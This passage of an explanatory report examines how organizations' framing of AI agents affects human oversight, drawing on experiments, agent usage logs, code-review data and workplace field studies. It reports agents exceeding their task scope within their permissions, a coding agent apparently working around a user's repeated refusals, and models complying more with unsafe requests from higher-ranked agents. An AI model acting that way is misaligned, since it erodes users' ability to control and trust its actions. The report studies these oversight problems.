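Respondents at companies that list agents were more often ordinary managers, as opposed to directors or executives (43 percent, against 30 percent at other companies), and more of them had a boss who encouraged the use of AI (71 percent against 53). Wiles and colleagues found that none of daily AI use, working in the technology industry or working for a large company accounted for the pattern. Companies that list agents tend to be large, but the shift in accountability was, if anything, larger at small companies.

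These checks do not cover experience with real agents, which may be the most obvious alternative explanation. A manager who has supervised a reliable agent for a year might check ALEX-3 less carefully because of that experience, whether or not the agent was on a chart. This would be the kind of complacency that the flight simulator experiments found.

The subgroup is also small. If 23 percent of the 813 managers worked at companies that list agents, it had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. A rough calculation from the draft's standard errors suggests that if the label worked the same way at both kinds of company, a gap in F1 at least as large as the one in the table would appear about 3 percent of the time. The figure is 0.4 percent for second reviews, and 6 and 7 percent for the two accountability results. The result for second reviews is therefore the strongest, and the results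 for accountability are suggestive at best.

A subgroup result is more convincing if the researchers planned the comparison before they saw the data. The study's entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for further review among its outcomes, but doesn't mention accountability or a split by organization chart. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether it included the split. In the researchers' favor, they asked about charts in the survey a week before the experiment, and they describe this split in the draft as their main test of differences between groups.

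(The draft also dates the experiment to January 2025. The registry gives January 9 to 16, 2026, and Wiles first heard of AI employees the October before, so the year in the draft is almost certainly a slip.)

The descriptions that managers read differed in more than the title. The tool group read that they had "recently started using" their tool, while the other group read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. It is reasonable to check a new tool more carefully than a colleague of six months. The tool group also read that they had drafted the documents themselves with the tool's help, while the other group read that ALEX-3 had drafted them. The experiment therefore tested a whole way of presenting AI, and its results don't show how much of the effect came from the word "employee" or from the chart.

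### From the draft to the headlines

Many readers will know this research as a simple claim that managers catch 18 percent fewer errors when they think of an AI as an employee. The researchers presented their findings in *Harvard Business Review* in May 2026. BCG's summary of that article, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), gives the 18 percent figure, a 9-point drop in individual accountability and an 8-point rise for the AI. It attributes these figures to a study of more than 1,200 managers and does not mention the subgroup. In the March draft, the accountability figures apply only to managers whose companies list agents. For all managers, the changes are about 2 and 3 points, and neither is significant by the usual standard.

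The 18 percent probably refers to recall, which fell by roughly that much in the subgroup, while the draft's 16 percent refers to F1. Either figure is defensible for about 190 people, but not for the 813 whose results the researchers analyzed or the 1,261 who took the survey.

Press coverage mostly repeated the general claim. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, reports that "people caught 18% fewer errors" with an AI employee than with a chatbot. Rogelberg, in *Fortune*, also reports that participants who read about an AI employee worried more about losing their jobs to AI. In the March draft, the label did not increase this worry in the experiment. The worry appears only in the survey, where managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate tended to feel less secure, an association that could have many causes.

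Krass, writing for an MIT research initiative where Wiles is a fellow, explains that the overall differences were insignificant and that the effect is in the subgroup. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* also explains this, but covers a July 2026 version of the paper. In that version, newly subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, error detection still falls by about 16 percent among managers whose companies list agents.

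According to Kropp, companies hoped that human traits and a place on the organization chart would help staff accept AI. The experiment found no sign that they did, but about 90 percent of the managers in the tool group already wanted to adopt AI tools, which left little room for an increase.

### Why a place on the chart might weaken checking

At companies that had made an agent's role official or taken a similar step, managers checked drafts less carefully when they read that the drafter had an official role. Making the role official may therefore not solve the problem of an agent making decisions that nobody gave it.

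The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, whose 1977 argument was discussed earlier, offer a possible reason. When an organization adopts a structure partly for appearance, the structure can have little to do with how the work gets done, and close inspection would expose the difference. Organizations therefore tend to inspect lightly, and their members assume in good faith that people with official roles are doing their jobs.

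A manager who sees ALEX-3 on the chart can assume, as with a human hire, that somebody checked that it was fit for the work. Wiles told HCAMag that managers tend to believe their organization wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. Somebody has usually interviewed a human hire and called a former boss, but an agent may be on the chart only because somebody added it.

Wiles and colleagues use Meyer and Rowan to explain why the label mattered only at some companies. At companies whose organization charts already include agents, "AI employee" is a recognized category. Elsewhere it is a phrase in a researcher's instructions, and managers can ignore it.

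This explanation does not easily account for the results for the human Alex, who was also on the chart. If a place on the chart earns good faith, managers should have checked Alex's work less carefully than the tool's, but they did not. Managers may already know how to supervise a recent hire, and may have trusted ALEX-3 as a colleague without giving it that supervision. They were about 8 points more willing to coach Alex than to give feedback to improve the tool, but there was no clear increase for ALEX-3.

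None of the descriptions told managers what the drafter could decide. ALEX-3 had a title and a place in the hierarchy, but the managers kept the formal authority to approve the documents. A company that adds an agent to its organization chart may also be giving it only a title and a position. The experiment is evidence against treating a title as a safeguard, but it did not test a written mandate with clear limits or the researchers' own advice, which includes giving each agent a human owner.

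An AI system can also have a boss's role without the title. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs in healthcare, finance and management, classifies a workplace AI as a "manager" when the organization expects people to follow its output and makes them justify departing from it. A system is an "assistant" if judging and overriding its output is a normal part of the job. By this definition, a company could turn an assistant into a manager without changing the organization chart, by requiring clerks to enter a reason on a form whenever they overrule it. If they don't have to give a reason for agreeing, agreeing is less work.

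People don't always shift responsibility to the AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that simply pairing an employee with AI can make the employee seem mainly responsible, particularly for morally sensitive decisions such as lending or hiring. This could be compatible with the managers' answers about ALEX-3, since managers may feel less responsible for a document than other people think they are.

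### Taking orders from an AI supervisor

ALEX-3 ranked below the managers who reviewed its work. Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott studied the reverse, an AI supervising people, in four experiments published in 2023. Participants received unethical instructions from either a human or an AI supervisor, and they were less willing to follow the AI's. This seems to be partly because they saw the AI as having less of a mind.

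On this evidence, giving an AI the rank of supervisor does not give it a human supervisor's power over people. An unethical order probably falls outside Barnard's zone of indifference, so people would stop to think about who is giving it.

The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts, by contrast, received no orders and could let an error through just by looking a little less closely. An agent could therefore gain more influence as a subordinate whose drafts people approve than as a boss whose orders they have to carry out. The two sets of experiments can't confirm this, because they differ in the task and the stakes as well as in rank. The AI supervisor's instructions were also unethical, and the same people might readily follow routine ones, such as which invoice to process next.

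A team from the University of Pavia and Harvard Business School registered a field experiment called *AI as Manager and Job Preferences* (2025). Going by its title, the experiment concerns which jobs people want, which is a separate question from whether they would obey an AI manager.

### Rank among AI agents

Companies increasingly have agents work together and often give each one a role in its instructions. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of bosses and subordinates, so job titles might affect how agents respond to each other even with no person involved.

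Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave six models roles such as manager and employee, or chief financial officer and accountant, and had them talk in pairs. In some conversations, one model asked the other for something unsafe. All six models complied more often when the request came from the higher rank, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. GPT-4.1, at the top of that range, complied with 9.8 percent of requests from a superior and 6.1 percent from a subordinate.

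Another model judged whether each reply counted as compliance, and it agreed with human judges only about 80 percent of the time. Random misjudgments would tend to hide a real gap more than create a false one, but they make differences of 2 or 3 points hard to measure. Higher rank also made a model 1.6 to 6.4 points more persuasive in ordinary arguments.

Barkett's master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), adapted the standard experiment from expectation-states theory. Two models each rated how positive a movie review was. Barkett then gave each model its partner's status and rating and let it revise its own rating. Barkett counted a revision toward the partner's rating as deference.

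Barkett called one copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, a "senior expert and team leader" and another copy a "junior trainee". The junior deferred in 59 percent of trials and the senior in 24 percent. Since the copies were equally capable, the titles alone produced the gap, much as they did between people in the original experiments.

Titles mattered less when one model was more capable than the other, and their main effect was to make the stronger model less likely to change its answer when it was senior. Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which deferred in about 78 percent of trials whichever title it had. Making GPT-3.5 Turbo senior did not help it, and both models then deferred in about three-quarters of trials. When GPT-4.1 nano was senior, it deferred in only 37 percent.

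These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and a movie review is very different from accounting work. But a similar effect would matter wherever one agent checks another's work. If a company has a second agent review the invoice agent's matches, instructions that call the invoice agent the senior one could make it less likely to accept valid corrections.

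## Usage records on how approval changes with experience

Most of the experiments described so far observed people during a single session with an unfamiliar system. Companies that sell coding agents have records of what people do after hundreds of sessions, including which actions they approve and when they stop the agent.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised the company's coding agent, Claude Code, up to early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval, which let it work without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

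Interruptions also became more common. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. (A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.)

Anthropic's preferred explanation for the rise in auto-approval is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise could also mean that checking has lapsed. After hundreds of uneventful prompts, a user may find them a nuisance and turn them off without watching the agent any more closely. The increase in interruptions favors Anthropic's explanation, because somebody who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

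More frequent interruptions are only weak evidence of closer supervision, because a user who approves each action can also stop the agent by refusing a request. Suppose such a user gets three requests per turn and refuses 3 percent of them, the refusal rate Anthropic later reported. The user then refuses at least one request in about 9 percent of turns (1 − 0.97³). If the user also interrupts in 5 percent of turns, the user stops the agent in roughly 13 percent of turns. Auto-approval removes the refusals, so a user who turns it on and interrupts in 9 percent of turns stops the agent less often than before.

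Many interruptions are also unrelated to mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user was correcting the agent or supplying missing technical context. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3 percent of turns.

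The figures on experience cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so users who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic says that some users may simply have been changing a default setting to suit themselves, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

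The longest turns also grew. Between the fall of 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then declined somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the change concerns a few ambitious jobs and not typical use. The increase was steady and didn't jump with each new model, which suggests that users' habits or tasks were changing along with the agent's abilities. But the records don't show whether users were watching during these long turns.

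These figures don't show whether users stepped in at the right moments. Anthropic's data on its own staff comes closest to measuring that. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less apparently did no damage, though Claude graded the sessions and may have missed some problems.

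Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, because people can test it before releasing it. A clerk who stops approving each invoice and watches for trouble instead has no such test, and may learn of a wrong payment only when a supplier complains.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on Anthropic's finding with outside data from almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding, because a stable overall rate could hide changes in individual users as they gain experience. The developers objected much more often after a turn had ended, with a correction, rejection or failure report after about 46 percent of prompts.

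Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code, so they were not simply accepting whatever it produced. Yet an automated scanner found that these sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. The two kinds of session may involve different kinds of project. Still, users could plausibly notice a broken button and miss a security hole, which causes no visible trouble until somebody exploits it.

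Users who watch instead of approving also depend on the agent to ask when it is unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, it asked in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

### Single commands and whole plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents.

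Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users click through prompts reflexively, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rejected plans show that users don't approve everything, but they don't prove that users neglect the commands. Users may reject a plan just to ask for changes, and those who know exactly which feature they want may have no opinion about a command that searches a folder. In Barnard's terms, most commands fall within the zone of indifference, unlike many plans.

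Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labor in about 400,000 sessions. By Claude's reading of the transcripts, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction for users who seemed expert in the task's subject and five for novices. The people who delegate more are therefore often those best able to judge the work, which is evidence against delegation being mostly a sign of inattention.

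Decisions about how to do a task can still have serious consequences. An engineer may decide to clean up a database and leave the commands to the agent. One of those commands may delete the wrong table, and the engineer would see the same kind of approval prompt for it as for the harmless ones.

Many users no longer see some of these prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Some of these rules are very broad. Permission to run any Python program, for instance, lets the agent do nearly anything the user's account can do. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off entirely. A standing rule can also outlast the task it was written for, like the write access in the earlier customer database example.

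These rules make the 97 percent harder to interpret. Actions that a rule already allows never produce a prompt, so more than 97 percent of all actions must go ahead unopposed. But users who keep their prompts on may be more careful than those who turn them off.

Anthropic published the figures to explain why an automated check would replace prompts as the default, so it had a reason to present human approval as careless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

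### What an approval rate hides

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are faulty. A careful reviewer catches 90 percent of the faulty requests, a careless one catches 15 percent, and both approve every sound request. Their approval rates look alike, at 98.2 and 99.7 percent, but the careful reviewer lets through two faulty requests and the careless one lets through 17.

Real reviewers also refuse sound requests, perhaps because they would have done the job differently. The last column of the table shows a reviewer who catches as few faults as the careless one but also refuses 15 sound requests.

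| | Careful | Careless | Careless and fussy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty requests refused | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Sound requests refused | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Approval rate | 98.2% | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| Faulty requests approved | 2 | 17 | 17 |

The careful reviewer and the fussy one now have the same approval rate. A higher rate isn't necessarily a bad sign either. If the agent improved until only three of its 1,000 requests were faulty, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.7 percent of the requests, the same rate as the careless reviewer of the worse agent.

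An organization can quickly tell these reviewers apart by planting errors among the requests. With five planted errors, the careful reviewer would catch at least three about 99 percent of the time, and the careless one would do so about 3 percent of the time. The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and reviewers must not be able to recognize them as plants.

A 97 percent approval rate means that reviewers refused 30 of every 1,000 requests. If 20 of those 1,000 were faulty, the reviewers could have caught all of them or none. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment with paid testers, but the 97 percent figure comes from ordinary use, where nobody knows how many requests were faulty.

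### Reviewing agents' code over several months

Approval rates are more informative when researchers follow the same reviewers over time and record what else changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does this for 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public projects in 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project that somebody reviews before the project adopts it. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

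| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Just over half of the reviewers approved more often, and 28 percent approved less often.

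Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval rates. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' work is good, a growing backlog may have pushed them to approve more, or repeated good experiences may have led them to inspect less. Yu and colleagues think the evidence best fits habituation under a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. In their view, reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have approved more without inspecting less.

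Fewer comments wouldn't by themselves show that reviewers had become less careful. Comments usually point out something that needs attention, so their number depends on the quality of the code as well as the effort reviewers put into checking it. If the agents' code got better, reviewers would comment less and approve more of it, even if they read every line as carefully as before.

On the same projects, approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7 percent in January 2025 to 41.7 percent in July, while approval of people's pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient overall. But the main agents in the study were all updated during 2025, so approval of their pull requests may have risen because the agents improved.

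Yu and colleagues argue that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, which would be evidence against the explanation that the agents improved. They fitted a separate statistical model to each reviewer, but experience and the date increase together, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so these models can't reliably separate the two. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly and that greater approval would be rational if the agents had improved. Checking how many approved changes later caused bugs would help show whether the agents' work got better.

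The evidence for a growing workload is also indirect. In the first half of their reviews, people reviewed a typical pull request 3.9 hours after it was opened, and in the second half the delay rose to 13.5 hours. The requests were probably waiting in a queue rather than being read all that time, which would make these reviewers a real-world example of Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss.

Even in the last tenth, reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' pull requests outright, compared with 97 percent for permission prompts. A review on a public project carries the reviewer's name, and the reviewer may have to maintain the code afterward. A permission prompt interrupts someone in the middle of other work.

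### People who call a chatbot "Master"

Approval records show what people let an agent do, but not whether they see it as an authority. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for more direct signs in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It measured "authority projection", or treating the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. In a mild case, a user might tell the AI that it is the expert on some subject. In a moderate case, the user regularly places the AI's judgment above their own. In a severe case, the user explicitly submits to the AI, such as by calling it "Master" and asking its permission for everyday decisions.

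Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the research puts them at about 1 in 3,900 conversations, or roughly 385 in the whole sample, and mild cases at about 1 in 175. Moderate cases were rarer than severe ones, at about 1 in 8,500, which is odd if people slide gradually from respect into submission. Role-play in some of the severe cases may partly explain this. The classifier also wrongly flagged a number of conversations in which users had made the AI call *them* "Master".

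The most common role users gave the AI was expert, mentor or advisor, which is closer to what happens in an office. Among conversations with at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, those in which the user treated the AI more strongly as an authority more often showed signs that the distortion had happened, such as the user regretting a message the AI had drafted. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to an expert is often appropriate and does not count as harm in itself.

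These low rates are weak evidence about organizations. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to end a relationship is entitled to make that decision, even on bad advice, but in a company the decision may belong to a colleague who never sees the conversation. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not detect a team gradually sending its questions to an agent instead of to its manager.

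The method would also miss most ordinary deference at work. Initial screening removed purely technical conversations, such as requests for coding help, and the ratings of authority projection depended on how users addressed the AI. The Meta employee who followed an agent's wrong answer on a forum would probably have been rated as showing no authority projection, since people can act on advice without replying to the adviser.

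Consumer chats could also overstate, in some ways, how much employees defer to agents. About 1 in 300 conversations in the sample showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, and people in that state may rely on a chatbot more than they would on an agent that sorts invoices. Employees also have colleagues who can tell them when the agent is wrong.

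## Field studies and surveys in workplaces

Researchers who spend months in a workplace can often learn whether the person who approved an agent's action really agreed with it and what they told colleagues afterward, which logs don't record. Several such researchers have watched analytic systems gain authority or fail to. Those systems predate today's agents and could only make predictions, not act on them, so the studies are better evidence about people's deference to a system than about the access it is given. Most of the studies also cover a single organization, so they can show how a system gained authority there but not how often that happens elsewhere.

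### Pretending to use a system

Stella Pachidi followed the introduction of analytics in a telecommunications company's corporate sales department. The salespeople understood their customers through personal contact and strong relationships, but technologists wanted them to work from a model's predictions instead. Pachidi reported in *Crunching the numbers* (2016) that analysts and users can clash over where knowledge comes from and what justifies a claim.

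*Make Way for the Algorithms* (2021), by Pachidi and colleagues, reports that the salespeople pretended to comply while avoiding any real change, and that the technologists presented the new system in a positive light. The pretense and the promotion reinforced each other, and the department ended up adopting the system in full.

The paper calls what changed a "regime of knowing", meaning what is worth knowing, how people should find it out and who has the authority to decide this. A salesperson who knew a customer well could presumably settle an argument about that customer before the change, but afterward the model's prediction was the kind of knowledge that counted.

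In Johnson and colleagues' account of how practices spread, people can mistake silence for approval. The salespeople went further and showed approval they did not feel. Workers could easily do the same with an agent. Suppose a company tells its clerks to use the invoice agent and counts how often they do. The clerks open the agent for every invoice, ignore its answer and match the invoices by hand. The usage figures look excellent, so the company decides that matching by hand is a waste of time and gives each clerk twice as many invoices. Partly because they pretended to rely on the agent, the clerks now have too many invoices to match by hand and have to rely on it.

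One case can't show that the pretense was decisive. The technologists might also have won if the salespeople had resisted openly, and the study had no second department where salespeople did so. But the case does give a reason to distrust adoption figures, since these salespeople would have been counted as users.

### Speaking for a system

In the Dutch police, a predictive system lost influence while the people who explained it gained some. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022), by Lauren Waardenburg and colleagues, draws on 31 months of fieldwork ending in April 2019. The police had built a Crime Anticipation System, which used past crimes and neighborhood data to predict where and when burglaries and similar crimes were likely, and showed the predictions as colored squares on a map. A researcher spent 565 hours observing the intelligence department of one city police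 station, which had about 15 staff.

Police managers wanted the predictions for planning patrols but did not want to operate the system, so intelligence officers operated it for them. "You lost me at http," one manager told an intelligence officer. Until then, these officers had mostly searched databases in a back office, and others in the police saw their work as low-status.

At first, the officers gave managers all of the system's results. Each week they made 168 menu selections and typed the results into a document, which managers found too long and vague to use. The officers then tried to learn why the system marked particular squares. The data scientists gave them a list of variables, but it didn't show which ones mattered for a given prediction. When an officer reported that the system was predicting car burglaries in places closed to cars, a data scientist answered that "it really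 was a parking area."

The officers looked in police records for reasons behind the predictions. They cut the list from about 28 time slots to five and from about 56 locations to two, dropped predictions that made no sense to them, and added notes on outdated locks or possible suspects. With the managers' encouragement, they added information about individuals, which the system's developers had left out to prevent profiling.

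Managers found this version much more useful. The station won a national award after burglaries fell by 47 percent in a year, and its managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, although burglary may have fallen for unrelated reasons. They also set aside about 20 minutes for the intelligence officers at the start of regular management meetings.

By the end of the study, the officers had largely stopped using the predictions. The local IT desk had built them a spreadsheet tool that summarized past crimes but made no predictions, and they based their advice on that and on their own judgment. The head of the department told them not to bother the managers with which tools they had used. The managers often checked their phones during the presentations but usually followed the advice.

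Aghion and Tirole's model fits this case well, since the managers were uninformed and the people with information made the decisions. But the managers were also wrong about whose judgment they were following. They thought the intelligence officers were interpreting the algorithm's predictions, when by then the officers were mostly substituting their own judgment. An audit of the algorithm for errors would have examined something that no longer had much effect on decisions. The officers had also exceeded their mandate, which was only to explain the predictions. Intelligence officers from other stations argued for replacing the predictions too, so the idea was not confined to one station.

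Callen Anthony found in a 2021 study of investment bankers and their analytical tools that people sometimes accept a system they don't understand. The intelligence officers didn't understand their system either, but they abandoned it. They also had the police databases, which they could search themselves and trusted more. Whether people defer to a system may depend less on understanding it than on having something to compare it with.

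### Deciding before seeing the answer

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI*, compared three departments of a teaching hospital in a major American city. Over ten months beginning in January 2019, they observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours and documented over 1,000 diagnoses.

Each department had an AI tool based on neural networks that reportedly performed well but didn't explain its results. The radiologists formed their own judgment before clicking to see the tool's, and the two often differed. Only the lung specialists regularly took the tool's results into account in their final diagnoses.

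When the lung tool marked something unexpected on a CT scan, radiologists zoomed in, scrolled through the neighboring images, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist investigated three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. When the tool's results failed to load, another radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician, and worked on a different case while waiting. After learning that the tool was down, this radiologist reluctantly finished the diagnosis without it.

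The breast specialists each saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on an average case. They glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed most of them as false alarms. They were not reassured when the tool left a worrying area unmarked. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an unmarked area that a colleague later judged benign. The tool may have been right, but Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term health records, so they couldn't tell whether ignoring the tool helped or harmed patients overall.

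The remaining department assessed children's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in a textbook. Radiologists there found the task straightforward and also mostly ignored their tool.

Seniority doesn't explain these differences, because senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. Lebovitz and colleagues emphasize whether radiologists investigated the results they disagreed with. A CT scan gives them far more to investigate than a single X-ray does, and the lung specialists had learned that the tool occasionally caught something they had missed. The tool seems to have gained standing because they could check its results and checking was sometimes useful. They formed their own judgment before examining those results, rather than deferring to the tool.

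The radiologists in the breast department were extremely busy, yet they ignored the tool, which doesn't fit the idea that overloaded people defer. This is probably because they had already reached a diagnosis before they saw the tool's result, so ignoring it took no effort. A manager who faces an approval prompt usually hasn't worked out an answer beforehand, and clicking "approve" is the quickest way to dismiss the prompt. Time pressure may therefore favor whichever answer comes first, whether it is the person's own or the AI's.

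If so, making people decide first would protect a team against too much deference, but the team would also lose some good advice. Regulatory guidelines required radiologists at this hospital to make their own evaluation before viewing the tool's results. The loss may be greater now than in 2019, since AI matches or exceeds physicians' performance, according to Knowable Magazine's account of how AI will change radiologists' jobs.

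RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, as saying that "we're stuck between distrust and dependence." Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol want AI systems and radiologists to have clearly separate roles. A hospital that adopted this approach would at least have to authorize the system in writing to make specific decisions.

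### Working with agents

Researchers have done less fieldwork on agents, and much of it relies on what people say about their work. An MIT working group published a report in April 2026 on more than 20 companies in four industry groups. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), workers in the AI applications the report examined spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The report found no consistent change in the skills their jobs required.

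This is useful evidence that supervision is becoming a larger part of some jobs, but it doesn't show whether the worker or the agent makes the decisions. A clerk who used to match invoices and now supervises an agent that matches them might have gained authority over the agent or lost the decision to it, and the job description would be the same either way.

*Let the Agent Do It?*, the October 2026 study of software practitioners, focuses more on individual decisions. Researchers at universities in Sweden, Australia and the Netherlands interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026. Thirteen worked for companies with more than 500 employees, and 14 used AI assistants every day. The interviews typically lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered how people respond when an agent asks for permission.

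Some interviewees described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project and found that it had changed others too. Another found that agents with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, the file that describes a project. Permission checks alone would not have flagged either case, because the agents' permissions covered these actions.

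One interviewee was debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode where it was supposed to ask before acting. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals.

The researchers point out that an agent may simply have found another way to do the task, which is often what its user wants. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may want it to find a method that needs no password, or may want it to give up on anything that would require one, but clicking "deny" doesn't tell the agent which. The Codex user had the formal authority to refuse and had used it several times, but still couldn't tell whether the agent was respecting the limits.

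People also handed over more control as they got used to an agent. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. That person and one other paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. A third described working to a three-hour deadline by having the agent generate the code and shipping it unread once it passed a test. None of the three described deciding to give the agent more authority.

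### What people say in surveys

The same researchers then surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The table gives some of their answers. A respondent could fall into more than one group.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result once the agent has finished | 52.3% |
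| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Skim permission requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Approve requests by default | 20.6% |

These figures describe the people who answered, not developers in general. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through industry contacts, Reddit and other social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. The sample was also small, so one respondent in five is only 22 people.

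The respondents may also have overstated how careful they were. In answer to another question, 75 people (70.1 percent) said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read the requests carefully. At least 24 people therefore claimed to pay close attention without claiming to read carefully. Some of them may check only the command or file name, which could be enough for a routine request. The paper also cites an eye-tracking study of code review that found a gap between what reviewers intended to do and what they did.

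About 77 percent of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Nearly 62 percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent would never give it full administrator rights. By contrast, 98 percent were more willing to grant read-only access. Approving harmless requests by default and stopping to consider dangerous ones is a sensible use of time, as long as people can tell the two apart.

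That may be harder than they think. Of the 115 respondents, 73 percent said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the 18 interviewees described their understanding as partial or nonexistent. About 63 percent of respondents had also doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 people must have given both answers, which are compatible because someone can know how an agent works in general without knowing what it did in a particular case.

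Larger surveys often come from companies that sell AI products to businesses. One such company, Adobe, surveyed over 1,000 full-time employees who use AI every week. Mousicos reported in *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (2026) that 68 percent said they take easy questions to an AI agent, while 4 percent ask their manager. For drafting difficult or high-stakes messages, 54 percent preferred an agent and 23 percent turned to managers or peers.

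These results are weak evidence that employees go to an agent instead of the person in charge. The survey left out everyone who uses AI less than weekly. Mousicos also describes the questions inconsistently, first as obvious ones and then as ones that workers would hesitate to ask leadership. An employee who asks an agent what an acronym means, to avoid looking foolish, isn't letting it decide anything. The answer about high-stakes messages is more interesting, although a person still has to choose whether to send the draft.

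Adobe's figures on training may matter more. Only one in three users had received formal training in agentic AI, and over half had learned by trial and error. Trial and error works well for learning what an agent's access lets it do, but someone in the company has to explain what the agent is authorized to do.

Surveys could measure unauthorized authority more directly by asking about a single occasion. The practitioner survey asked what people let their agents do rather than whether their employers had approved the agents. A better survey might ask respondents to recall the last time they used an agent's work, then ask whether their employer had approved that agent for that task, whether they had checked the work before using it, and what would have happened if they had disagreed with it. An employee might use an approved agent and check its work every time, yet have no way to overrule it.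 Another might paste text from an unapproved agent into a report and rewrite half of it. A survey that asked only whether the agent was approved would flag the second employee, although the first employee's agent has more authority.

### Who gains when a system gains authority

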